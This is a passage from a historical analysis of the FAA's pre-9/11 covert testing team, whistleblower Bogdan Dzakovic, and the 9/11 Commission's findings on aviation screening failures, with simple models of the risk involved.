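The law was part of the problem because it required Kaplan to send the case to the department that contained the FAA. Within that department, the Inspector General was probably the most independent choice. The 9/11 Commission gave outsiders a second chance to question those involved. Its staff interviewed Boivin on September 17, 2003, according to the National Archives' *9/11 Commission Memoranda for the Record (MFRs)*.

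### Accountability and retaliation

Kaplan rejected one part of the government's answer. She had asked what it had done to hold the people responsible for the mismanagement accountable. Loy replied that the former red team members had other jobs and that none of them worked in the TSA's new covert testing program, which he said removed any concern about continued mismanagement.

The Office of Special Counsel pointed out that this answer seemed to blame the testers. Mead's findings had implicated officials above them, and Loy had not said what happened to those officials. Flynn and Boivin had already retired, so they would have been hard to discipline, but Dzakovic said that other managers still had roles in aviation security and that the TSA had promoted many of them. Kaplan called the reply unreasonable, recommended that future oversight of the TSA take up the question, and closed the file.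 Sullivan (2004), in *Former FAA Special Agent Writes To Thomas Kean*, was still complaining that August that FAA managers had not been held to account.

In early 2002, Dzakovic said in a public statement that his lawyers had warned him not to count on the law to protect him. He said that if the government took away his security clearance, he would not be eligible for protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act. He kept his job, but the FAA removed him as a team leader, and the TSA later gave him duties that he called make-work. He said he spent most of 2002 punching holes in paper and assembling orientation binders for new employees. In late January 2003, around the time Kaplan asked about his situation, the TSA moved him to a position that Loy said would use his skill at assessing threats, which Dzakovic disputed. Dzakovic also said the TSA had treated Hancasky similarly for answering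 the investigators' questions honestly.

The evidence of retaliation is mixed. The FAA grounded the whole red team right after the attacks, before Dzakovic filed his disclosure, so the grounding cannot have been a response to it. The TSA also kept every former member out of covert testing. But Kaplan called him a valued senior member of the team and could not see why the TSA had shut him out of the new program entirely. The TSA may have kept him from running tests because it wanted a fresh start, though that would hardly explain why it assigned an experienced security agent to punch holes in paper.

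Dzakovic filed a separate retaliation complaint, which Kaplan's office was still investigating in March 2003. It is unclear how the complaint ended. When AviationPros later reported on his case, he was earning about $110,000 a year at the TSA for what he called "entry-level idiot work", which included updating agency phone books. A TSA spokesman would not discuss the retaliation charge but said Dzakovic had found a productive position and was a valued contributor.

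## The 9/11 Commission's diagnosis of a failure of imagination

Kaplan had blamed mismanagement at the FAA. The following year, the 9/11 Commission gave a broader explanation of why the government had been unprepared. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 final report, argued that the attacks had revealed failures in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The first, usually called the "failure of imagination", became the best known. It doesn't fit the red team's story well, because most of the weaknesses the team reported took little imagination to see.

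The commissioners used "imagination" to mean more than guessing a terrorist's next method. They thought senior officials had never fully grasped how many people al Qaeda might kill, or how soon. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, wrote to National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice asking her to picture the day after an attack that had killed "hundreds" of Americans, and the commissioners noted that even he did not write "thousands".

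Under policy, the commission said two administrations had failed to find a response equal to the danger of al Qaeda's sanctuary in Afghanistan. Under capabilities, it said the government had relied on institutions left over from the Cold War. Under management, it said agencies had not shared information or put anyone in charge of following a case across borders. The commission did not expect bureaucracies to be naturally imaginative, so it called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

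### A method for anticipating surprise attacks

The commissioners thought the government already had methods for avoiding a surprise attack. Intelligence agencies had developed them over the decades after Pearl Harbor, mainly with the Soviet Union in mind. The commissioners reduced these methods to four steps and checked whether anyone had applied them to aircraft used as weapons. Most of the work of applying them would have fallen to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center.

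| Step | Applied to aircraft as weapons | What happened before September 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack | Work out how terrorists could use a hijacked or explosives-laden plane | The center did no such analysis |
| Identify signs that would reveal the most dangerous plans | Watch for extremists learning to fly large jets or trying to buy flight simulators | The center drew up no list of signs |
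| Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible | Tell agencies to look for such cases and report them | Nobody set this requirement |
| Adopt defenses, or at least arrange for an earlier warning | Examine the defenses aboard aircraft and against a plane that terrorists controlled | Neither intelligence agencies nor aviation security experts did so |

Each step depends on the one before. No terrorist had ever flown a large jet in an attack, so an analyst planning one on paper would soon have noticed that the plotters needed a pilot willing to die, which would have made flight training a sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix reported that possible terrorists were taking aviation training in Arizona. In August, immigration agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a Minnesota flight school. The director of central intelligence received a briefing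 on the arrest titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on warning because nobody had listed flight training as a sign to look for. The commissioners concluded that the warning methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried."

The demonstration is persuasive but somewhat unfair, since the commissioners applied the method to the one scenario they knew had happened. Before the attacks, analysts would have had to repeat it for truck bombs, boats, missiles and many other threats. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands. Still, analysts had regularly used the method for al Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they could apply it to a few especially dangerous possibilities, but the difficulty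 was deciding which ones to include.

The red team's work was most relevant to the last step. The commissioners wrote that the FAA reacted to specific, credible threats and that nobody in the government had taken on the broader job of warning about domestic vulnerabilities. They were right that nobody had taken on the job of analyzing attacks that had not yet happened, but their statement leaves out the FAA's own testers, who had been looking for domestic vulnerabilities since 1990.

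### What officials had and had not imagined

The Gore Commission's report is good evidence for the diagnosis because it did not mention suicide hijackings or the use of aircraft as weapons, even though the commission had consulted experts inside and outside the government in 1996 and 1997. The commission worried mainly about bombs, although it also criticized lax screening of passengers and their carry-on items. The military's air defense command did imagine aircraft being used as weapons, but only aircraft arriving from overseas. Planners of one exercise considered having a hijacked airliner crash into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and too distracting from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

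Other officials had come much closer to imagining the September 11 attacks. In 1995 a man arrested over a plot to bomb airliners told Philippine authorities that he and his accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. FAA officials took part, and the exercise ended without a clear answer on how to stop the plane.

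At the 9/11 Commission hearing in May 2003, Roemer read out six intelligence reports from 1995 to 2001 about plans to use aircraft as weapons, including one about the World Trade Center. He said the CIA had sent several of the reports to agencies including the FAA, and asked Garvey why the FAA had not done more to consider such an attack in the United States. Garvey answered that investigators had followed up on the reports and generally found the sources not credible, and that the threats mainly concerned overseas targets. Roemer replied that one of the targets, CIA headquarters, is in Virginia.

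The strongest evidence that someone had imagined the attack comes from inside the FAA. In early August 1999, the agency's security intelligence office summarized what it knew about the threat of a hijacking by Osama bin Laden's followers and listed a few main scenarios, including a "suicide hijacking operation". The analysts judged this unlikely and called it "an option of last resort", because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, an extremist cleric in an American prison, and other captives.

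This reasoning had some basis. In December 1998, a briefing for President Clinton described a bin Laden plan to hijack a plane and free prisoners. The CIA's *Planning by Usama Bin Ladin to Hijack U.S. Airplane* (1998), a raw intelligence report from the day before, went to FAA headquarters and other recipients. Its heading also mentioned a "successful circumvention of security measures" at an American airport, so the FAA received word of a hijacking plan and a security weakness in the same message.

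The FAA analysts treated one reported motive as the only one al Qaeda could have. Suicide attacks were already a principal tactic of Middle Eastern terrorists, and al Qaeda had carried them out with truck bombs. The 9/11 Commission did not think it far-fetched that the group would use planes the same way. It also noted that nobody had examined what kind of "dialogue" al Qaeda wanted, and that the CIA had written no analysis of possible hijacking scenarios for the FAA to compare with its own.

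The FAA repeatedly considered the possibility of suicide hijackings but did not act on it. Staff of the 9/11 Commission found that the agency's Office of Civil Aviation Security had officially considered the threat since at least March 1998. In a presentation to airlines and airports in 2000 and early 2001, the FAA dismissed it, saying it had seen no sign that any group was considering such an attack. The staff found no evidence that the FAA had credible, specific intelligence of such a plot. But the lack of reports was little reassurance about the United States, where several of the FAA's top intelligence officials said they had a serious blind spot.

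In the spring of 2001, the FAA also briefed security officials at 19 of the nation's busiest airports. 911plus quotes an account of these briefings from John Farmer, a former senior lawyer for the commission. FAA briefers said that a domestic flight would be harder to carry out for hijackers who wanted to exchange hostages for prisoners, but would probably suit them better if they meant to "commit suicide in a spectacular explosion". This judgment was more careful than the one in the 1999 paper because it considered what would follow if the assumption about motive was wrong.

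After the commission's report came out, FAA spokeswoman Laura Brown said that nobody had contemplated suicide hijackers before September 11, according to AVweb's *…Operational Mayhem*. Her claim was clearly wrong about the FAA's intelligence office, though it may have been how things looked elsewhere in the agency. *Adaptation*, the section on the FAA in the final report's third chapter, describes an intelligence unit that was not deeply involved in making policy. Neither Garvey nor her deputy routinely read the unit's daily intelligence, and Garvey was unaware of much of what it had collected on hijacking. Similarly, the red team's members could describe a danger in detail but had no say in how the FAA responded.

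### The FAA in the final report

The 9/11 Commission was harsh about the FAA under capabilities. It called the agency's ability to take "aggressive, anticipatory security measures" especially weak. The commissioners thought that any serious study of a suicide hijacking could have led officials to:

- expand the no-fly lists
- search passengers whom CAPPS had selected
- put air marshals on domestic flights
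- harden cockpit doors
- prepare crews for a different kind of hijacking
- adjust the training of air traffic controllers and air defense managers

The list does not include better detection of hidden weapons at ordinary checkpoints, though poor detection was the weakness the red team had documented most often. Better detection would have helped against any armed hijacker, so perhaps the commissioners left it out because they were looking for changes that only the new scenario would have suggested.

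The commission came closer to the red team's experience when it wrote, more generally, that agencies sometimes match their abilities to their mission by defining away the hardest part of the job. Officials, it said, accept as given that finding and fixing glaring vulnerabilities would be too costly, too controversial or too disruptive. This describes the FAA's dealings with the airlines well, including the cost-benefit test that held up the rule on screening companies. But it has little to do with imagination, since such officials already know that the vulnerabilities exist.

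The commissioners' discussion of management is almost entirely about intelligence agencies. Their main example is how the CIA lost track of two future hijackers after a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. They compare the agencies to hospital specialists who order tests and prescribe drugs with no attending physician to coordinate them. The FAA's handling of red team reports would have been another good example, because headquarters, the field offices and the testers each had part of the information and nobody tracked whether the airlines had fixed anything.

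Neither this chapter nor *Adaptation* mentions the FAA's red team. The chapter uses the phrase "red team" once, for analysis from an enemy's perspective, which the Counterterrorist Center had not done. *Adaptation* states that checkpoints often missed even obvious test items, but attributes this to "numerous government reports". The endnotes to *Counterterrorism Evolves* cite the staff's interview with Boivin, the red team's manager, but only to support passages on checkpoint screening and the rules for small knives.

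A separate study by the commission's staff, covering the four flights and aviation security, gave more detail than the final report about the weaknesses the FAA knew of. According to the National Archives' *Research Our Records*, the government first released the study in January 2005 and put out a less redacted version that September. According to a news report on the restored passages, summarized by OODA Loop (2005), officials had known months before the attacks of repeated security lapses at two of the three airports the hijackers used. A report prepared for the FAA in 2001 had also warned that screeners' ability to detect possible weapons had "declined significantly" in recent years, and the commission found that the agency had done little about it.

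### Gorelick and Dzakovic

The disagreement over what a red team is for had come up more than a year earlier, near the end of the 9/11 Commission hearing. Jamie Gorelick, a commissioner and former deputy attorney general, told Dzakovic that a red team could test known vulnerabilities, such as screening or unlocked doors, but she thought its best use was to test for unknown ones, which required intelligence or imagination. She said testers could read novels to get an idea of what enemies might be thinking, or ask intelligence agencies what to worry about. She asked whether the red team or anyone else in FAA security had gone to those agencies and tried to imagine the next threat.

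Dzakovic did not think aviation security required much imagination, because there were basically two threats, hijacking and bombing. Gorelick objected that a hijacker who wants a ransom requires different defenses than one who means to fly the plane into a building. Dzakovic replied that security's job was to keep hijackers and their weapons off the plane and worry about motives later. He acknowledged that procedures during the flight might differ.

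Gorelick answered that Dzakovic's argument covered only the first line of defense. If that failed, she said, a barred cockpit door or a backup system for reporting a hijacking could still help, and officials might add such measures if they expected a different kind of attack. She asked again whether anyone in the FAA's security chain had imagined one. "Not that I am aware of," Dzakovic said. Gorelick accepted his argument as a baseline but not his conclusion that there was nothing further to do.

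His answer was wrong about the FAA, whose intelligence office had described the possibility of a suicide hijacking in 1999. He had led red team missions for years, yet he apparently still did not know this in 2003. The intelligence office belonged to the same division that received the red team's reports, so an official there could have asked the team to test defenses against a suicide hijacking.

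Dzakovic's argument suits an agency that cannot predict its enemies, because a checkpoint that reliably finds guns and bombs protects against hijackers with any motive, including motives nobody has thought of. He had told the commissioners earlier that the only remarkable thing about the hijackers' tactics was "how unremarkable" they were. In his view, the red team had already shown that the FAA did not enforce even its own minimum standards, so the agency had plenty to fix before trying to imagine new attacks.

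He weakened this case when he said that the hijackers had not needed box cutters and could have taken over the planes with things already on board. If so, keeping weapons off the plane could not have been a complete defense, and what happened after boarding mattered more than he allowed. Crews had learned to cooperate with hijackers, land safely and let the authorities take over, on the assumption that the hijackers wanted something they could negotiate for. FAA training materials gave crews no guidance for dealing with violent hijackers. A red team working as Gorelick suggested could have found this gap without testing checkpoints, by running a hijacking with no demands in a flight simulator.

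The weak point in Gorelick's argument is the likely response from the FAA and the airlines. Her idea was not new to the FAA, because the 1997 White House commission had already asked for red team tests that anticipated what a capable enemy might try. If the team had reported that crews were unprepared for suicidal hijackers, its report would have gone to the same headquarters that had failed to follow up on its earlier ones. Airlines had resisted paying to fix weaknesses the team had demonstrated, and they would probably have resisted harder over one that no terrorist had yet used.

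Mead's testimony that day supported both of them. He wanted regulators to think through more scenarios and to have the authority to act on them. But he also said "a lot of people knew about" the old system's weaknesses for many years, and that the government should not tolerate long delays in fixing such problems. Slade Gorton, another commissioner, asked him and Garvey to name the next challenge nobody had thought about enough. Garvey said no one could foresee every scenario, so security needed several layers and some unpredictability. Mead named cargo on passenger planes, a weakness specialists already knew about. He then recalled that a cruise industry spokesman had just said screening passengers would bring his business to a halt and asked who would pay for it, which Mead said he had heard before from another industry.

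*Counterterrorism Evolves* records that Gorelick and two other commissioners recused themselves from the commission's work on aviation security. Her view should therefore not be taken as the commission's official position on the FAA.

### Critics of the diagnosis

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, drew a different lesson when he reviewed the final report for The New York Times in August 2004. He argued that it is almost impossible to take effective action against something that has never happened before. In his view, people can easily imagine a new kind of attack, but they will not accept the cost and inconvenience of preventing it until it occurs. He therefore doubted that reorganizing the government would help much.

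The 9/11 Commission partly anticipated this objection. It warned about the distortions of hindsight and wrote that a major effort is hardest to mount "while a problem still seems minor". It conceded that a costly change to air defenses would have been "a tough sell" before anyone had carried out a suicide hijacking, but it faulted the air defense command for not examining the available intelligence and trying to make the case. This answer is reasonable because officials can be at fault for not trying to persuade others, even if they would have failed.

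Posner's argument explains the lack of hardened cockpit doors better than it explains the state of the checkpoints. Hijackers had carried guns aboard American planes since the 1960s, and a bomb had destroyed Pan Am flight 103. When the FAA told airlines to find hidden guns and bombs, it was asking them to pay for protection against kinds of attack that had happened before.

The political scientist Amy Zegart blamed organizational problems more than a lack of imagination. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she argued that the CIA and FBI had failed to adapt to terrorism after the Cold War, even though officials and outside panels had recognized the danger and recommended many reforms. She attributed this failure to the agencies' structure, culture and incentives, and to the difficulty of reform in a divided federal government. Her book is about intelligence agencies, but the FAA's long delay over the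 rule on screening companies fits the same pattern.

### Three different failures

An official can fail to conceive of an attack, conceive of it but judge it unlikely, or know about a weakness and leave it unrepaired. The phrase "failure of imagination" does not distinguish among these failures, which call for different remedies. The Gore Commission apparently never considered suicide hijacking, and the 9/11 Commission's four-step method might have helped it do so. The FAA's analysts did consider it, so they needed someone to challenge their assumption that al Qaeda would want to negotiate.

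A low estimate is still much more useful than no estimate, because new evidence can raise it. Bayes' rule shows how:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an arrest like Moussaoui's is 20 times as likely if there is a suicide hijacking plot as if there is none. An analyst who had put the chance of such a plot at 5 percent should raise it to about 51 percent after the arrest. One who had put it at 0.1 percent should raise it to only about 2 percent, but a 2 percent chance of thousands of deaths still deserves attention. An analyst who had never thought of the attack would have no estimate to raise. Staff of the 9/11 Commission found that the FAA knew of Moussaoui's arrest before September 11 but did not learn of the Phoenix agent's warning until well afterward.

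Misjudging how likely an attack is can also make a known weakness look acceptable. In 1993 officials rejected a proposal to ban all knives from aircraft cabins because small blades were hard to detect and more sensitive metal detectors would have caused many more false alarms. According to an endnote in *Counterterrorism Evolves*, an FAA threat assessment the next year warned that hijackers could threaten crews or passengers with "short blade knives, which are allowable on board aircraft." Accepting this risk to keep the lines moving was defensible if hijackers wanted to negotiate and crews could get everyone down safely by cooperating, but much less so if the hijackers meant to crash the plane.

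The red team's main findings did not depend on imagining a new kind of attacker. The FAA considered bombs the greatest danger to airliners, and the team showed that screeners missed hidden bombs. But the commission's staff found that many people in the system took more than a decade without a domestic hijacking or bombing as confirmation that screening worked, despite some 20 years of published reports that it did not.

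## Whether repairs would have stopped the hijackers

It is unclear how much the repairs would have helped on September 11, 2001, when all 19 hijackers got through the checkpoints and boarded four transcontinental flights. The red team had mainly shown that screeners missed hidden bombs and guns. The hijackers seem to have relied instead on short knives, which even a perfect screener would usually have handed back. The most detailed evidence is in the commission staff's *Staff Report* (2004) on the four flights.

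### The passengers CAPPS selected

The FAA's no-fly list had only 12 names. Two of the hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, had been on a State Department watchlist since late August, but the FAA never received their names.

CAPPS did better, identifying ten of the 19 hijackers, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Notes* to its final report. This count includes Hazmi and his brother Salem. A ticket agent at Dulles marked them for extra scrutiny because one had no photo identification and could not understand English, and because the agent found both suspicious.

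| Flight | Hijackers | Selected | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 5 | 4 | One man's bags held until he boarded, two men's bags scanned for explosives, no effect on the fourth |
| United 175 | 5 | 0 | None |
| American 77 | 5 | 5 | Two men's bags held until they boarded, no effect on the other three |
| United 93 | 4 | 1 | Bag scanned for explosives and loaded after he boarded |

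An earlier 9/11 Commission staff statement listed only nine hijackers selected by CAPPS, the computerized passenger prescreening system. It left out Mohamed Atta, the leader, whom CAPPS apparently picked at random when he checked in at Portland, Maine, for a connecting flight to Boston.

Four of the ten selected hijackers had no checked bags, so selection did not affect them. For three others, the airline only held their bags until they boarded, which protects against a bomber who stays behind but not against one willing to die. Kean and Hamilton, the commission's chairman and vice chairman, called the selection "irrelevant to stopping the attacks" in *Without Precedent*.

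Under a manual system that the FAA introduced in August 1996, screeners also searched selected passengers' carry-on bags or checked them for explosives. The FAA dropped this requirement when it computerized the system. A designer of CAPPS told the commission's staff that policymakers had feared screeners would concentrate on the selected passengers and neglect everyone else. The staff thought that delays, complaints and the risk of discrimination had also influenced the decision. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Department of Justice had opposed searching selected passengers' belongings at the gate.

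The *Staff Report* adds that officials limited the extra scrutiny to checked bags partly because they believed checkpoint screening was working well enough. The red team's checkpoint tests in 1997 and 1998 contradicted this belief, and the FAA then had almost three years to reconsider. At the alert level in force on September 11, the FAA's contingency plan called for screeners to pat down selected passengers or check them with a hand wand, and to search their carry-on bags. But the order that set up CAPPS did not require this, and surveillance video of the hijackers shows no sign of it.

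### Through the metal detectors

Airlines set the metal detectors to go off when a passenger carried at least as much metal as a .22-caliber handgun. Of the checkpoints the hijackers used, only those at Portland and Dulles had cameras. The Portland video shows Atta and Abdul Aziz al Omari walking through the detector, picking up their bags and leaving the camera's view within 12 seconds. They apparently set off no alarm, and nobody opened their bags. They then had to pass another checkpoint in Boston.

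At Dulles, three of the five hijackers set off the first metal detector, and two of them, Majed Moqed and Nawaf al Hazmi, also set off the second. A screener checked both men with a hand wand and let them through. An expert who reviewed the video for the 9/11 Commission (2004) found that the screener had clearly failed to find out what set off the alarm in either case, as he was supposed to, and rated his work "marginal at best". Hazmi had an object clipped to his back pocket that the investigators could not identify. Screeners also swiped his shoulder bag for traces of explosives, a test that would not have revealed a knife.

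FAA rules had once required "continuous" and "random" hand searches of carry-on bags. By the late 1990s, swiping bags for explosives had largely replaced these searches, and FAA officials said airlines often ignored even that requirement. The expert saw no random checks of either kind in the videos.

These checkpoints were not unusually bad by the FAA's measures. In the two years before the attacks, screeners at the Newark checkpoint found 80 percent of metal test objects. Screeners at the main Boston checkpoint for American 11 performed at or above the national average overall, but below it with metal detectors. The Dulles checkpoint was below average with both metal detectors and X-ray machines. The FAA never tested any checkpoint with short knives, because they were not approved test objects. The red team did not test Boston's checkpoints in those two years, and in 2000 and 2001 it concentrated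 on explosives.

### Knives, box cutters and Mace

The FAA told screeners to use "common sense" about what counted as a dangerous weapon. The airlines' trade associations wrote a more detailed checkpoint guide, which the FAA approved.

| Item | Status on September 11 |
|---|---|
| Guns, explosives, and knives with blades of four inches or more | Banned |
| Mace and pepper spray | Banned without the airline's express permission |
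| Box cutters | Restricted by the airlines' guide: not allowed in the cabin, but passengers could put them in checked baggage |
| Knives with blades under four inches | Allowed, unless a screener considered them "menacing" or local law banned them |

The guide did not explain how to tell a restricted box cutter from a permitted pocket utility knife. Screeners also seem to have rarely used their discretion over menacing knives. When the commission's staff asked whether screeners used such judgment, someone who had overseen screening for an airline replied, "It didn't work that way." In 2000, the main Boston checkpoint for American 11 reported confiscating 13 guns, eight grenades and no knives.

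The hijackers bought several knives that the rules allowed. Atta bought two Swiss Army knives and a Leatherman, a folding multi-tool with a sharp blade that locks open. Three of the United 175 hijackers bought short-bladed knives or multi-tools, and Nawaf al Hazmi bought Leatherman tools two weeks before the attacks. These purchases do not prove what the hijackers carried on board. Atta left a large folding knife in a checked bag that missed the flight. At the United 93 crash site, the FBI recovered 14 knives or pieces of knives, including a box cutter.

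People on all four planes reported knives. Only one caller, a passenger on American 77, mentioned box cutters, which became the best-known weapon of the attacks. Callers reported Mace on American 11 and United 175, and a bomb or the threat of one on every flight except American 77. The commission's staff thought the bombs were fake.

### The report of a gun

An FAA summary written on September 11 mentioned a shooting on American 11. If a hijacker had carried a gun through a Boston checkpoint, the red team's warnings about missed firearms would have been directly relevant to the attacks.

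The commission's staff concluded that the report of a shooting was wrong. The FAA had attributed it to an American Airlines employee, who denied making it. Two flight attendants who described the hijacking by telephone both reported stabbings but no gun. The supposed shooting victim was in seat 9B, where witness accounts placed a passenger whom a hijacker had stabbed. The FBI and the GAO also looked into the story but could not substantiate it, and investigators found no sign that any hijacker had bought a firearm. Officials most likely garbled the account of the stabbing as they passed it along.

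The staff wrote that nothing suggested guns on the other flights, which is slightly too categorical. One passenger on United 93 told his wife he thought a hijacker had a gun, while another said he saw none. The first passenger seems more likely to have been mistaken, since nobody else reported a gun, but his call is at least weak evidence.

### In the cabin and at the cockpit door

Once on board, the hijackers faced little opposition. The FAA had 33 air marshals but assigned none of them to domestic flights. Crews had learned to cooperate with hijackers. An airline training video from 1984 showed a hijacker holding a short-bladed knife to a crew member's throat and warned that knives were always a threat.

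Nobody knows exactly how the hijackers got into the cockpits. The doors were weak enough to force, and the same key opened the cockpit of every Boeing 757 and 767. All of American's flight attendants carried a copy. On United 175, the key was in a bin above the first row, in front of two hijackers sitting in the second row.

A stronger door would have helped little while crews were supposed to cooperate with hijackers. In early 2001, the head of the pilots' union's security committee said that if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck, "I'm going to open the door" (quoted in *Adaptation*). At 9:24 a.m. on September 11, the crew of United 93 received a warning to beware of cockpit intrusions. The captain asked his dispatcher to confirm it at 9:26, and the hijackers attacked at 9:28.

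### Why better screening might have changed little

In its 2004 staff statement, the 9/11 Commission concluded that the hijackers "did not count on a sloppy screener". The hijackers had observed the system on surveillance flights, and the staff believed they had practiced their plan on test flights and expected it to work at any airport. A screener who found a short knife would most likely have returned it.

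A simple model shows how much this rule mattered. Let *d* be the chance that a screener finds a hijacker's knife, and *c* the chance that he takes it away once he has found it. If five hijackers each carry one knife and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses his knife is

1 − (1 − *dc*)^5

The figures below are invented. They assume that screeners take away 5 percent of the permitted knives they find and all of the banned ones.

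| Rule on short knives | Screeners find 10% of knives | Screeners find 90% of knives |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 2.5% | 21% |
| Banned | 41% | More than 99.9% |

Banning the knives would have done more to stop the hijackers than raising the detection rate from 10 to 90 percent, and doing both would have helped far more than either alone. But the metal detectors of the time were not set to find such small objects, and a team that lost one knife would still have had four left.

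Dzakovic acknowledged that the hijackers could also have used things already on board. The passengers and crew of United 93, for example, prepared to throw hot water at the hijackers. Because crews were trained to cooperate, a hijacker mainly needed a believable threat.

### Where it might have mattered

American 77 offers the strongest case that repairs would have stopped the hijackers. Two of its hijackers set off two metal detectors each, nobody found out why, and a passenger later reported that the hijackers had box cutters. If a box cutter caused one of the alarms, a careful screener should have kept it out of the cabin. But the alarms could equally have come from permitted knives or harmless objects. And the screeners' guide let a passenger put a box cutter in his checked baggage, so the hijacker could still have boarded without it.

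Searching the carry-on bags of everyone CAPPS selected would have covered all five hijackers on American 77 and four of the five on American 11. It might have turned up the banned Mace that the hijackers on American 11 used to drive people toward the back of the plane, and losing it would have made that takeover harder. But nobody reported Mace on American 77 or United 93, and the hijackers took over those planes anyway. The searches would also have missed every hijacker on United 175 and three of the four on United 93, unless a discovery elsewhere had alerted those airports in time.

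The red team's work on mock bombs is most relevant to the hijackers' supposed bombs. The FAA's 1994 threat assessment had warned that someone could hijack a plane with a fake bomb. On United 93, one passenger described a bomb in a red box and another described one strapped to a hijacker's waist. If the hijackers carried convincing fakes in their bags, an X-ray operator who could find the red team's mock bombs might have found these too. But the hijackers could have assembled the fakes on board from objects that looked harmless on an X-ray.

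Interviews might also have helped. At the United counter in Boston, an agent had to repeat the standard security questions very slowly to two of the hijackers. Even if they had failed to answer, the airline would only have checked their bags for explosives. In Portland, a ticket agent noticed that Atta seemed close to losing his temper. The commission's staff suggested that additional screening might have exposed a "rattled hijacker". That is possible, but many innocent travelers speak poor English or get angry at ticket counters, and an interviewer would have needed the authority to keep someone off a flight on suspicion alone.

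Deterrence is harder to judge. The hijackers had studied the system in advance, so a stricter one might have discouraged them or made them change their plan. Truly random searches would have been especially difficult to plan around. If screeners had searched 10 percent of passengers at random, the chance of searching at least one of the 19 hijackers would have been

1 − 0.9^19 ≈ 86%

The staff thought the plan might have failed if several hijackers had been unable to board. But as long as screeners returned short knives, a search posed a serious risk only to someone carrying Mace, a box cutter or a suspicious device. The hijackers had reportedly been told to use items that checkpoints could not detect, so stricter screening might have led them to leave Mace, box cutters and suspicious devices behind.

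### Judging the repairs one by one

Six main repairs follow from the public record of the red team's findings, but most would have had little direct effect on the September 11 attacks.

| Repair | Likely effect on the attacks |
|---|---|
| Matching bags to passengers | None, because the hijackers boarded with their bags |
| Better detection of bombs in checked bags | None, because the plan did not depend on checked bags |
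| Better control of access to secure areas | Probably none, because the evidence suggests they used passenger checkpoints |
| Better detection of guns at checkpoints | Probably none, because the report of a gun was almost certainly wrong |
| Better detection of bombs at checkpoints | Possibly some, if the hijackers carried convincing fakes |
| Better use of hand wands and closer supervision | Possibly some, especially at Dulles |

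The list includes supervision because the red team had reported a lack of it at checkpoints. Government censors blacked out most of the other checkpoint problems in the released version of the *Staff Report*. Access control would have mattered more if the checkpoints had been stronger, because attackers who could not get weapons past a screener might have looked for an unlocked door.

The red team's findings could have made a larger difference indirectly. If officials had accepted that checkpoints were unreliable, they might have gone back to searching the carry-on bags of selected passengers. They might then have looked harder at what screeners were allowing through and banned short knives. Each step is plausible, but the FAA would probably have had to take several of them to disrupt the plot, and even then the attackers might have adapted.

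### Right about the system

The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Security-Related Findings and Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (2005) reported that the commission found al Qaeda had exploited known weaknesses in aviation security. The most important of these were the rule allowing short knives and the policy of cooperating with hijackers.

The red team was right that screeners missed hidden bombs and guns. Its tests showed that someone could probably have carried a real bomb through a checkpoint, which gave the FAA good reason to act even though doing so would probably not have prevented the September 11 hijackings.

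Screeners at Dulles let two hijackers through without resolving their alarms, and callers on two flights from Boston reported Mace, which the rules banned. James May, president of the airlines' trade association, knew of no breach of the screening rules that had contributed to the attacks. Nobody can show that these lapses decided the outcome, but they violated rules the airlines already had.

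## Why organizations discount adversarial tests

Garvey called the red team's results very valuable, and managers used some of them to ask Congress for better equipment. FAA officials did not claim that the results were false, but the national detection rate that the FAA reported came only from field tests, in which screeners did much better. At the 9/11 Commission hearing in May 2003, Roemer asked Dzakovic whether the FAA had judged one airport by the red team's detection rate of about 3 percent, the field office's 90 percent, or some combination. Dzakovic spoke of a "big division of labor" between the two groups but described no rule for combining their results.

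Without such a rule, officials could decide case by case how much weight to give an unwelcome result. Researchers who have studied similar behavior at NASA and elsewhere mostly attribute it to psychology, organizational habits or politics. But some discounting is reasonable, and the FAA had a few good arguments for it.

### The reasonable case

A common way to estimate the risk of an attack is to multiply three quantities:

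risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is how often someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. A red team measures only vulnerability. The Frankfurt tests showed that a bomb in a suitcase would probably get past the X-ray operators, but not whether anyone planned to plant one. An agency that repaired every weakness its testers found, regardless of the threat, would soon run out of money.

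The FAA's information about the threat was mixed. May testified that the agency sent airlines 15 information circulars in 2001 before the attacks. Four mentioned hijacking, three of them only in general terms. But in April 2000 the FAA's head of security had told a Senate subcommittee that members of foreign terrorist groups were in the United States and that a few groups had "well established capability and infrastructures here". Dzakovic read this statement to the commission as evidence that the attacks should not have been a complete surprise.

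Even when the threat is uncertain, a red team's result can greatly change the estimate of risk. If officials believe that 10 percent of attempts would succeed and the true figure is 90 percent, the risk is nine times what they thought, however likely an attack is and however much harm it would cause. They could reasonably ignore this if the original risk was negligible, but if it was already large enough to justify screening every passenger in the country, they should at least have reconsidered how they screened them.

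The formula also treats the three quantities as independent, although attackers choose their targets. A group that learns a checkpoint is weak becomes more likely to try it, so high vulnerability can raise the threat.

Organizations also discount these tests because the agents have little to fear. An agent caught with a mock bomb can show his identification and go home, while a real attacker faces prison and may look nervous. Dzakovic's own views give this argument some support. He thought an interview with an experienced questioner was the best deterrent to terrorism, which would make sense only if real attackers found it harder than his agents did to stay calm.

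This justifies discounting the red team's results, but probably not by much. If real attackers succeeded only half as often as the red team, a 90 percent success rate for the team would correspond to 45 percent for attackers, more than four times the 10 percent implied by the field offices' results.

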